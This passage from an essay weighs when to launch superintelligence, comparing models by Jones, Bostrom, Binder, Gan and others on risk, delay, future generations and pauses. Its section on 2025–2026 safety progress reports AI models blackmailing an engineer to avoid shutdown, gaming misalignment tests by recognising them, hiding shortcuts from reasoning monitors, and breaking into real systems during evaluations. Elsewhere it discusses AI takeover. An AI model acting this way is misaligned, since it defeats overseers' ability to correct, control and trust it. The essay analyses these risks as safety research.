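| *γ* | Growth of 10%, death rate unchanged | Growth of 10%, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption, death rate unchanged | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
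|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If *γ* is 2, even unlimited wealth justifies a risk of only about 7 percent. It can raise the value of a year of life from 6 to 7 at most, and ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that gain anyway. Longer life, however, adds whole years, each worth at least 6. By Jones's equation, halving the death rate without extra growth would justify a risk of about 26 percent, so longer life accounts for most of the 29 percent in the table. A person also has the same reason to avoid dying of cancer as to avoid dying because of AI, so a large enough reduction in one danger can make up for an increase in the other.

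These results depend on treatments arriving immediately. If the death rate halved twenty years after the launch, the acceptable risk with *γ* at 2 would fall from 29 percent to about 23 percent. Extending life much further raises the acceptable risk less than Bostrom's simple model suggests. With Bostrom's 1,400-year life expectancy, Jones's equation gives about 50 percent instead of Bostrom's 97 percent, mainly because Jones gives less weight to years in the distant future.

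Like Bostrom's simplest test, Jones's model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones notes that anyone who thinks extinction is worse might accept less risk than the table allows.

A later paper by Jones, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), calculates how much people now alive should pay to make AI safer. American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's income. Jones supposes that AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years, that money could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a year's national income would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of national income on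 safety every year for the decade. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

He chose these numbers without much evidence, so he also ran ten million simulations with different ones. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of national income, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

Delaying superintelligence is another way to trade some of its benefits for safety. Jones leaves delay out of his 2023 model, though he notes that waiting may be best while the risk can still fall. His equations can still be used to calculate how much a delay would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Suppose a launch today carries a 10 percent risk, success would raise growth to 10 percent and halve the death rate, and *γ* is 2. Waiting a year is then worthwhile for people now alive if it lowers the risk to about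 9.5 percent or less, so the risk must fall by just under 5 percent of its initial level in that year.

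## Whether future generations settle the matter

Jones's calculations leave out people who don't exist yet. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counted them and concluded that making sure humanity survives matters far more than how soon advanced technology arrives. He was writing about technology in general, but people now use his argument to defend delaying superintelligence, even if many people alive today would die during the delay.

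### Lives lost each second

Bostrom starts with what is lost through delay. Stars are shining on empty planets, and an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support people with good lives. Those people can't exist until somebody settles space.

His estimate covers the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which has about 10¹³ stars. He assumes that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could carry out 10⁴² operations per second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. The number of simulated people who could be alive at once is then

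10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each of them lives for about a century, a century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second.

Readers who doubt that a simulated person would be conscious can use his second, lower estimate, which assumes ten billion biological humans living around each star. That makes 10²³ people, and each second of delay would lose more than 10¹³ lives, over a thousand times the number of people on Earth.

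These totals matter only if the future lives would be worth living, if each life counts fully no matter how many others there are, and if a life counts the same whenever it is lived. Bostrom thinks weaker versions of the last two assumptions would be enough, because the numbers are so large. He also assumes that nobody else has already settled the supercluster, which is one reason he doesn't count the rest of the universe.

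### Why safety still wins

A delay loses only the first part of the future, while extinction loses all of it, so this is an argument for putting safety ahead of developing technology as fast as possible. Suppose a civilisation that settles space would last a billion years. If it started ten years late, it would lose ten of those years. A one-percentage-point increase in the chance that it ever starts is worth 1 percent of a billion years, or ten million years. On this view, people should accept a delay of up to ten million years in return for one percentage point of safety.

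The number of lives per second doesn't affect this result, because it multiplies both sides. An estimate of 10¹³ gives the same ten million years as one of 10²⁹.

Delay also shrinks the part of the universe that humanity could ever reach, because space is expanding at an accelerating rate and distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. A signal sent today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away, but a signal sent later would reach fewer of them. According to *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), each year of delay puts about three more galaxies out of reach, or one part in five billion of the total. Losing 1 percent would take 50 million years, and losing 20 percent would take about a billion. These proportions are much the same for spacecraft at any speed above 2 percent of the speed of light. They depend on the standard model of cosmology,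 in which the expansion keeps accelerating.

By Ord's figure, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it improves humanity's prospects by more than one part in 500 million. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste* puts the loss from delay lower, at one part in ten billion a year. By that estimate, a decade of delay would lose about a billionth of the future's value, while a 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe would lose a thousandth, a million times as much.

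This does not mean that humanity should wait ten million years, because wars, pandemics and other dangers continue during a delay. If they carry an existential risk of 0.1 percent a year, the expected loss from that risk is five million times the loss from the lost galaxies. So there is a best launch date on the impersonal view too. Bostrom originally planned to analyse it in his 2026 paper, but a simple version of the analysis takes only a few lines.

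Let *h* be the yearly existential risk from everything else, *p* the current risk of a launch, and *r* the speed at which safety work reduces *p*, as in his timing formula. Waiting a little longer removes launch risk at a rate of *rp*. It also exposes humanity to the other dangers at a rate of *h*, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is *h*(1 − *p*). The best time to launch is when the two are equal, at a risk of

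*p* = *h*/(*h* + *r*).

The table compares this with the simple formula for people now alive, starting from a launch risk of 50 percent.

| Yearly safety progress | Other existential risk per year | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 10% | 1% | 9.4 years | 17 years |
| 1% | 0.1% | None | 170 years |
| 1% | 1% | None | None |

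In the first row, humanity has about a 95 percent chance of surviving both the wait and the launch if it waits 38 years, and about 81 percent if it waits 9.4 years. At the present death rate, about 2.4 billion people would die during the 38-year wait. In the last row, the other dangers are so great and safety research is so slow that even someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival should launch immediately, despite a 50 percent risk.

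### If you have to be alive to benefit

The 2003 paper gives a different answer for utilitarians who hold a person-affecting view. If nobody now alive would live to see space settled, extinction would shorten each of their lives by about 40 years. Bostrom considers that a huge disaster, but one roughly comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease. A person-affecting utilitarian would have no simple rule for choosing between preventing extinction and working on those problems.

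But he thought some people alive in 2003 might survive long enough, if scientists learned to stop ageing. Technological forecasts have such a poor record that he considered it overconfident to put the chance below 1 percent. The survivors might live for billions of subjective years with greatly improved minds. A 1 percent chance of a billion years is worth ten million years on average, compared with the 40 that people could otherwise expect. This assumes that extra years and abilities don't lose much of their value as people get more of them. He accepted that extra money does lose value in this way, since Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means.

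Someone hoping for such a life could miss it if humanity goes extinct or if they die of old age first, so they need speed as well as safety. Someone who gives moral weight to possible future people should always choose safety when the two conflict.

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom works out how to balance speed and safety for people now alive. This is consistent with his earlier position. He had already written in 2003 that the person-affecting view gives much more weight to speed, and he now analyses that view at length.

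### A future without humans

Matthew Barnett, an advocate of faster AI development, would reject a ten-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The 2003 argument implies that he should gladly accept it. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he gives several reasons for not following the argument.

Barnett's main objection is that AI differs from an asteroid. A large enough asteroid could permanently end intelligent life on Earth, but an AI that killed everyone would presumably survive and could build its own civilisation, settling the galaxies that humans would have settled. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but intelligent life would continue. He therefore weighs those eight billion lives against the billions that AI could save or improve, and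 leaves the astronomical number of potential future lives out of the comparison.

Some AI disasters would leave no successor to humanity. One commenter on the essay points out that somebody could use AI to create a deadly virus before machines can maintain themselves. If the virus killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the AI would stop running.

An AI civilisation might also contain no experiences at all, which would make it what Bostrom once called "a Disneyland without children", a rich and busy world with nobody to enjoy it. Barnett thinks this worry is confused, because he sees no reason to believe that only biological brains can produce experiences that matter. Anyone who relies on the figure of 10²⁹ lives has to agree with him that computers can support conscious minds, since all those lives are simulated. But they can still doubt that this particular AI would be conscious,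 or that it would use the galaxies to create happy beings. Another commenter suggests that its mental life might consist of brief, disconnected episodes, or even agony.

An AI that replaced humanity might also have poor values. A defender of the replacement argument can answer that every generation dies and leaves the world to people with somewhat different values, and that AI learns from human writing much as children learn from their parents. But children also share their parents' biology and upbringing, so they probably resemble their parents far more than an AI that had just killed everyone would resemble humans.

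A third commenter argues that Barnett's objection works only if the AI's future would be almost exactly as good as the human one. If it would be 90 percent as good, one percentage point of takeover risk reduces the future's expected value by 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. By Ord's figure, removing that risk is still worth a delay of five million years. If the AI's future would be better than the human one, the result is reversed, and someone who looked only at the far future would have to welcome the takeover. The objection therefore leaves the astronomical numbers in the calculation and makes the answer depend on a guess about the minds of machines that nobody has built.

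### Whether the difference would last

Barnett replies that preventing a takeover now may only postpone it. If humans will lose control eventually, a delay gives them perhaps a few more centuries in charge, which hardly matters over a billion years. He thinks supporters of delay have to show that it would put the world on a permanently better path.

The commenter answers that this works only if the eventual loss of control is certain. Even if loss of control were 99 percent likely, a 1 percent chance of permanent human control would keep the stakes enormous. Assuming an AI's future would be 90 percent as good, one percentage point of safety would still justify a delay of 50,000 years. The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are guesses, and someone who put the chance of permanent human control at one in a billion would get a delay of about two days.

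Barnett also doubts that anyone can predict such distant effects. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over the next twenty or thirty years, even with plenty of data. Almost nobody would support a devastating war because of its supposed benefits over the next billion years. Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that nobody can justifiably believe that anything we do today will make a noticeable positive difference a billion or more years from now. One of his arguments is that any action might have infinitely many unforeseeable good and bad effects, in which case the usual ways of adding up its consequences no longer work.

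Extinction is the most plausible exception, because it leaves no later generation to change anything. The effects of a housing policy, by contrast, become hard to trace because later generations change the policy, move away or build something else. Rough predictions about a more capable newcomer may also be possible. One commenter imagines somebody five million years ago who learned that humans were about to appear. That person could not have predicted cities or governments, but might have guessed that humans would become dominant and that there would be fewer chimpanzees.

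This exception is weaker for AI than for an asteroid, because we can predict that a fatal takeover would leave no humans, but not what the AI would do next. Barnett's claim that nobody knows how the next billion years would go under AI is therefore well supported. His case is weaker if he concludes that only people now alive should count, because most of the people who might exist over the next few centuries have not been born yet, and those centuries are much nearer than a billion years away.

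Barnett's own example of a bad trade, a ten-year delay that lowers the risk by one percentage point, shows how much future generations matter. If superintelligence could have prevented all 620 million deaths during those ten years, the delay leads to a net loss of 538 million lives, since the lower risk saves 82 million people now alive on average. Now suppose that seven billion people are born in each future century, and that preventing one of those lives from ever starting is as bad as a death. The lower risk then counts as saving another 70 million lives on average per century, and the trade becomes worthwhile once we include everyone born in about the next 770 years. If superintelligence could have prevented only half the deaths, it takes about 330 years.

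Someone can still object that a person isn't harmed by never existing. Better forecasting would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what matters.

### Deciding while unsure

Many people find both views partly convincing. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) propose treating this doubt like doubt about facts. People lock their bicycles even when theft is unlikely, because losing one would be much worse than turning a key. Similarly, someone could weigh each moral view by how confident they are in it and how much is at stake if it is right.

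In one example, everyone alive could give up 0.1 percent of their lifetime well-being to lower the chance of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. With seven billion people, the sacrifice equals the well-being of seven million whole lives. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, with seven billion new people each century, there would be 70 trillion future lives. On the total view, which adds up everyone's well-being impersonally, a one-in-100,000 chance of saving them is worth 700 million lives. Subtracting the sacrifice leaves a net gain of 693 million lives, 99 times as large as the sacrifice. Someone should therefore accept it if their confidence in the total view is more than about 1 percent of their confidence in the person-affecting view.

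The same method applies to the ten-year delay that lowers the risk by one percentage point. Suppose someone divides their confidence between the total view and the person-affecting view. They should accept the delay if their confidence in the total view is greater than the 538 million lives lost to the delay divided by the number of future lives it saves. The table shows this threshold.

| What would happen otherwise | Future lives saved on average | Confidence needed |
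|---|---|---|
| Humanity lasts a million years | 700 billion | 0.08% |
| The same, but an AI that replaced humanity would create 99% as much value | Equivalent to 7 billion | 7.7% |
| Humanity lasts 1,000 years | 700 million | 77% |

The last row is realistic if other dangers never decline, because an existential risk of 0.1 percent a year gives humanity 1,000 more years on average. The tiny percentage in the first row therefore depends on humanity becoming much safer after it survives AI. It also depends on AI being a poor replacement for humans.

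All three rows assume that a year of good life for an existing person is worth the same on both views, so the views differ only on whether possible people count. Some philosophers would instead rescale the views to give them equal influence. Greaves and Ord find that the total view can then still prevail in some cases because of the number of possible people, but only under more complicated conditions. They leave open whether it would prevail in realistic cases.

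The method itself is also controversial. It implies that someone with only slight confidence in the total view should prefer a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living to billions of very happy people. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who see this as a reason to reject the method. A simpler rule is to follow whichever view seems most likely. But someone who divided their confidence among many views might then act on one they thought only 10 percent likely, even when a different action would be better according to all the others.

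The number of future people may also matter a great deal on another impersonal view, the average view, which judges outcomes by how well people's lives go on average. According to *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, when there are enough people whom our choices don't affect, the average view gives nearly the same answers as a view that adds up lives, counting each only by how far it exceeds some threshold. If future lives would fall below that threshold, having more of them would make things worse, and their number would be a reason against protecting the future.

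The same large numbers are also a reason to avoid a delay that brings no progress on safety. If safety researchers made no progress for ten years while other dangers carried an existential risk of 0.1 percent a year, the delay would lower humanity's chance of survival by up to one percentage point. With the figures in the first row, that would mean an average loss of up to 700 billion future lives, more than a thousand times the number of people who would die during the delay.

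## How much safety a year of delay buys

People who disagree about how much future generations matter can still nearly agree on a launch date if safety research is fast enough. With a 50 percent launch risk, other existential dangers of 0.1 percent a year, and safety progress of 1 percent a year, the best launch date for people now alive and the best date for humanity's survival are 170 years apart. The gap is about 29 years if safety progress is 10 percent a year, and less than five years if it is 50 percent.

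So the moral dispute matters most when safety research is slow. Nobody has measured how fast it is.

### The condition for waiting

Binder's 2021 model gives a simple test for whether to wait. Waiting improves humanity's overall chance as long as the chance of a successful launch grows by a larger percentage than the chance of surviving the wait shrinks. If *s* is the chance that a launch would succeed and *h* is the yearly danger from everything else, people should wait while

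(1/*s*) × d*s*/d*t* > *h*.

Suppose safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. When the risk is 50 percent, a year of work raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, a proportional gain of 10 percent. Waiting is then worthwhile unless the other dangers are enormous. When the risk is 10 percent, a year raises the chance of success only from 90 to 91 percent, a gain of about 1.1 percent. When the risk is 1 percent, the gain is about 0.1 percent. If the other dangers also come to 0.1 percent a year, the time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 1 percent.

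A government that saw a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction in a nuclear war would launch a superintelligence much earlier, at a risk of about 9 percent. If the background danger never falls below some fixed level above zero, in Binder's model it is always best to launch eventually, however dangerous the system is, because waiting forever makes extinction certain.

The test covers only the next moment, so it can mislead when progress is uneven. Researchers might achieve little this year and a great deal next year, once they have a better model to study. Waiting through the unproductive year could then be right even though the test favors launching.

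### A regulator with two promises to keep

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a single AI laboratory. The lab divides its growing computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable, and doing safety research. Its models start out able to automate software engineering and end up better than top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this progress takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of human control.

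Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how productive safety research has to be for a regulator to keep two promises. The first is that the danger will never exceed a monthly ceiling. The second is that no new capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The limit is 12 months because a rival could catch up in about that time.

The danger comes partly from running a model and partly from moving to a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion, and knowledge from early models keeps protecting later ones. Without any of it, running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, so disaster would arrive after about eleven days on average. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, which corresponds to an average of about 20 months. (Divided among three companies, it allows each about 1.6 percent a month.)

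The final hazard is therefore about 57 times the ceiling, and researchers have to halve it about 5.8 times. If the lab puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of permitted delay.

If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, even 30 months is not enough, and no rule can satisfy both promises. The threshold is probably higher in practice, because the lab also needs some of its computing power to develop the models.

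Gan's solution is for the lab to first spend a year entirely on safety research, leaving its models as they are. Computing power doubles every six months, so the lab ends the year with four times as much. It can then follow its original development schedule, a year late, with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. This policy works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. At the assumed productivity, it is 2 percent.

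Customers get nothing for two and a half years, but over five years they lose only 13 percent of the value of the lab's services, because most of that value comes after the final model is finished. Gan's figure leaves out the people who die during the delay, who are fewer than 1 percent of the population each year. If a loss of control would kill everyone, lowering its probability by 67 percentage points prevents far more expected deaths than the delay could cause.

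### Where the numbers come from

| Input | Value in the scenario | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of development at full speed | 18 months | Judgment of the AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Judgment of the AI Futures Project |
| Chance under a strict safety regime | 40% | Judgment of the AI Futures Project |
| Time a rival needs to catch up | About 12 months | Judgment of the AI Futures Project |
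| Growth of computing power | Doubles every six months | Gan's assumption, close to the past trend |
| Computing power for safety at full speed | 5% | Gan's illustration |
| Hazard that ordinary safety research removes | 8.3% a month | Gan's calculation from the 75% and 40% judgments |

The figure of 8.3 percent a month matters most, and Gan derives it from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a strict regime could reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats that regime as a year-long pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to achieve the reduction. Because the 8 percent result follows from that judgment and not from any observation of safety research, it isn't evidence that the research is this productive.

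The opinion is also optimistic. At 8.3 percent a month, a year of ordinary safety research removes about 64 percent of the hazard. No rule can meet both promises unless this yearly figure is at least 45 percent, and Gan's policy requires at least 51 percent. If ordinary research removed only 10 percent of the hazard a year, a lab that devoted all its computing power to safety would need about 14 years to get below the ceiling.

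Some of the other guesses matter less. Forecasters and surveyed AI researchers have put the risk at 5 to 25 percent instead of 75, but Gan's method lowers the ceiling in proportion, so the regulator needs the same productivity. If development takes 36 months at full speed, Gan's policy needs only 59 percent of the assumed productivity, but customers lose 43 percent of five-year services.

It matters much more whether early safety knowledge still applies to later models. If half of it becomes useless as the models improve, the policy works only if research is more productive than the scenario assumes.

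Fading knowledge also affects when to pause. If knowledge lasts, a 12-month safety pause does the most good at the start, when it reduces the risk from 75 to 15 percent. In the final month, a pause makes things worse, because the lab is already running a dangerous model and has little development left to protect. Bostrom expects a late pause to be worth more, since researchers will have better models to study. In Gan's scenario, the best pause starts much later only if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge also fades. It then starts in the tenth month and leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

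### When going faster is safer

Slowing down can do harm if safety research achieves nothing. In Gan's scenario, a limit on capability research that delays the final model by a year would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab would run each dangerous model for longer.

An immediate year-long pause would lower the chance by 4.7 percentage points even if researchers learned nothing, because the lab would have more computing power afterwards and so would get through the most dangerous stretch faster. This assumes that taking the later steps in quick succession doesn't make each one more dangerous.

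Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the general case for speed. They assume that the danger in any year depends on the technology people have. Suppose civilisation has to pass through a stage that carries a 0.1 percent risk of disaster each year. If the stage takes a century, the total risk is about 9.5 percent. If progress is twice as fast, it takes fifty years and the total risk is about 4.9 percent. Stopping halfway would be worst, because the yearly danger would continue until disaster struck. They also imagine the world returning to its condition in 1924. Life might be safer at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this were repeated enough times, a standoff would presumably end in disaster.

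Growth also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore expect danger to rise at first and later fall, as some kinds of pollution have done. Faster growth brings the safer period sooner. In one of their examples, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of long-term survival, and jumping ahead by ten years of progress raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. In a later version of the paper, they conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may well be high.

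This is a good argument against slowing all technology, but it applies less clearly to AI, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give some of the reasons themselves. Much of the danger may come from moving to more capable systems rather than from time with existing ones. If ten new generations of models each carry a 2 percent risk, the total risk is about 18 percent whether they take five years or ten. If hurrying raises the risk of each to 3 percent, the total is about 26 percent.

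Their result also assumes that safety technology speeds up along with everything else. They give a counterexample in which protective measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and a large enough acceleration turns a fair chance of survival into certain catastrophe. People who want to slow AI fear something similar. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, cites Yudkowsky's view that the work of building an unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than the work of building a safe one. If so, extra people and money would mostly speed up the dangerous work. The commenter also noticed that faster growth seemed to increase the risk of extinction over the first hundred years in one of the draft's graphs.

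Greater wealth won't help if people notice the danger too late to spend anything on reducing it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises this possibility for AI whose values become fixed before anyone understands the risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't oppose regulation. They think people who want to reduce existential risk should favour targeted measures that do little harm to general progress. A short pause in training frontier models might qualify today, but it would be harder to call that pause targeted if AI did most scientific research.

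### Learning from use

Barnett doubts that a pause would make AI much safer. In his view, aeroplanes, cars, lifts, electrical systems and anaesthesia became safe because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, while long periods of thinking or narrow laboratory experiments contributed much less. He believes AI works the same way, since language models have become better at doing what users want and at keeping to safety guidelines as companies have released them. On this view, a pause mostly interrupts the process that makes AI safer.

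His history is largely right, but a pause can also be part of that process. In 1954, airlines stopped flying the de Havilland Comet after two of the jets broke up in the air. While the planes were grounded, engineers repeatedly pressurised a fuselage in a tank of water and found that metal fatigue was responsible.

The main objection to Barnett, raised by Yudkowsky and Soares, is that the first failure of a superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. Barnett's method works for failures small enough to recover from, so it helps with superintelligence only to the extent that dangerous behaviour shows up in weaker systems first. He thinks the only argument for worrying that models merely pretend to be aligned is that it is logically possible. If he is right, we can learn a lot about the next models from how today's behave.

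Even on his view, speed has a drawback. One reader of his argument pointed out that people find it harder to adapt to a technology that changes very fast. If a much stronger model replaces the current one every few months, people have less time to find each one's flaws.

People could also keep using existing models during a pause in building stronger ones. In Gan's scenario, half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, because researchers get it from work such as studying models already in use. That half would continue even if all the computing power served customers during the pause. Barnett's argument is stronger against banning current AI than against holding it at its current level for a year.

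### Safety progress in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on one kind of misbehaviour. Its researchers place a model in a fictional company and give it a chance to do something seriously wrong. In one scenario, the model can blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down by threatening to reveal his affair, and some Claude 4 models did so. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested ways to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 percent of such scenarios.

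They first used about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations, which lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a training set almost three times as large lowered it to about 1 percent. Conversations in which the AI advises a person with an ethical dilemma worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text as that larger set. Training on these conversations also improved the model's behaviour in a broader audit. In a separate experiment, documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, along with stories about AIs that behave well, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

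Claude Opus 4.5 came out about six months after the Claude 4 models and scored zero on these tests. This is real progress, and it came from understanding why some training methods work better than others. But the tests measure only part of the total risk. Kutasov and colleagues write that aligning superintelligent AI is still unsolved, and that they can't rule out situations in which Opus 4.5 would choose to do something catastrophic.

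A low score can also mean that a model has learned to pass the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell close to zero after it was trained on imitations of the tests, yet it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Sonnet 4.5 also often recognised the tests, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on research into how models work internally, describes how this helped it score zero on misalignment.

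Training could also hide misbehaviour from people who read a model's written reasoning. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model might stop mentioning shortcuts but still take just as many. Researchers who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would then think it had become much more honest.

Written reasoning may become less useful for this kind of check anyway. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers at Anthropic are therefore working on ways to directly inspect what happens inside a model. The advice experiment shows that training can carry over to very different situations, but Lindsey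 writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 show how models behave outside these tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security evaluations. The company had removed the models' safeguards against hacking for those evaluations. It blamed the incidents partly on poor operational security, and also on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in reports on earlier models but had not managed to remove them.

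Counting incidents wouldn't measure the rate of safety progress either. People now give AI agents more work and more access, so the number of incidents could rise even if each task had become safer. Companies may also be looking harder for incidents and disclosing more of them.

### From test scores to a rate

The right launch date depends on how fast the risk from superintelligence falls, but current tests measure how today's models behave in situations researchers have thought of. The same test results could occur whether that risk is falling quickly or slowly.

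Suppose, with invented numbers, that a launch today carries a 50 percent risk, with 40 points from failures that also appear in current models and 10 points from failures that appear only in systems too capable to test safely. If researchers spend a year eliminating every failure they can observe, the test scores become perfect and the risk falls to 10 percent, a reduction of 80 percent. If only 10 of the 50 points come from observable failures, the same work produces the same perfect scores but leaves a risk of 40 percent, a reduction of 20 percent.

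People who see the same evidence can therefore reach very different conclusions about the future. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) says most current models are fairly well aligned. evhub would probably choose the values Claude 3 Opus would reach on reflection over those a median human would reach, though it would be close, but is still very worried about future models.

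The rate could also change quickly if AI takes over more of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents read the literature, proposed ways to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery, and trained models to test them. Their best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The improvements held up in conversations unlike the original tests and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting from human ideas didn't help the agents.

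This shows that some safety research can accelerate along with AI, which weakens the fear that it will keep to a fixed schedule. But Chen and colleagues chose problems where existing tests can measure progress. An automated researcher has no such test for whether a model is hiding something, and people may not notice its mistakes. AI could therefore greatly speed up safety research on observable failures while barely speeding it up on hidden ones.

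Researchers can learn more about hidden failures by creating some on purpose. They can train a model to have a secret aim, give it to colleagues who don't know the aim, and record how often and how quickly the colleagues find it. If they repeated this every year with the newest models, they would at least learn whether detection was getting better or worse, though only for the kinds of aims that people had thought to plant.

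## Whether a delay can be arranged, and what trying would do

If people knew how fast safety research was progressing, they could work out how long to wait, but somebody would still have to make everyone wait. Bostrom's timing models assume a single decision-maker can choose the launch date. In reality, companies, governments and investors each have some influence over it and want different things, so aiming for the best date could lead to a much worse one.

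Bostrom discusses this under the heading "theory of second best", an idea from economics. When one part of an ideal plan is impossible, carrying out the other parts can be worse than following a different plan. His own advice to hurry to AGI and then pause is an example. In a scenario where AGI is twenty years away and a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk, hurrying and then pausing for 1.3 years lowers the risk to 26 percent. But if developers hurry and competition then prevents the pause, they launch at 50 percent. Without hurrying, twenty years of ordinary safety research would have lowered the risk to about 18 percent, even with no pause.

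Campaigning for a pause is also a gamble. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the present course leads to a launch with a 20 percent risk. A well-run pause would lower this to 10 percent, and a botched one would raise it to 25 percent by shifting the work to less careful developers. The campaign reduces the risk on average only if a resulting pause has more than a one-in-three chance of being well run.

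### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom compares three ways a pause could happen. The leading developer could stop and use up its lead, a government could order its companies to stop, or several governments could agree on a ban.

A leader's pause ends when a rival catches up, so it is short and unlikely to become permanent. The rival might agree to stop too if the danger were very clear, but an agreement becomes harder to arrange as more competitors reach the same level.

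A government moratorium can last longer than a pause by a single company because it binds every company in the country. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the United States could stop for about a year before China caught up. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to last too long if it comes from a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. He thinks it would be better in theory for governments to allow a launch once developers met a safety standard, but he doubts that anyone could define the standard precisely enough.

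An international ban could last for years or decades. The AI Futures Project's proposal would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). An international ban is also the kind of delay most likely to become permanent, because if it worked, development would stop everywhere.

| | Leader uses up its lead | Government moratorium | International ban |
|---|---|---|---|
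| Likely length | A few months | About a year, unless rivals also stop | Years or decades |
| Enforcement | None needed | Auditors inside companies | Inspections in every country that has enough chips |
| Risk of becoming permanent | Low | Higher, especially after a mass movement against AI | Highest |

How hard a moratorium is to enforce depends on what auditors have to check. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order a pause today with little preparation by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Gan notes that auditors would then only have to confirm that companies weren't using any of it to train or improve models.

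A looser rule would reserve 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, so the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish nearly everything they did with the 25 percent. A company that used that share to improve its models would fund the work alone and share the results with its competitors. A limit on risk itself would be the hardest to enforce, because assessors would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe was, and nobody could prove that their estimate was biased.

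### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Most of them involve one of five mechanisms.

A pause might lead developers to work in secret or move to countries with weaker rules. If the law exempted national security, the work might move into the military, where there would be less public oversight and more interest in weapons. Frontier training would be difficult to hide or relocate because of the data centres and chips it needs, and a pause of a few months might end before anyone had built replacement data centres. Keeping the work out of the military would be harder. A government could bind its own projects as well as private ones, but it would probably do so only if it could check that its rivals had done the same.

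Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so AI could advance very suddenly when the pause ended. In Gan's scenario, a lab that halts for a year comes out with four times as much computing power and can do research twice as fast. If it then returned to full speed, it would finish the planned 18 months of development in about 11. The pause would have delayed the final model by only about five months, and people would have had less time to adapt to each model along the way.

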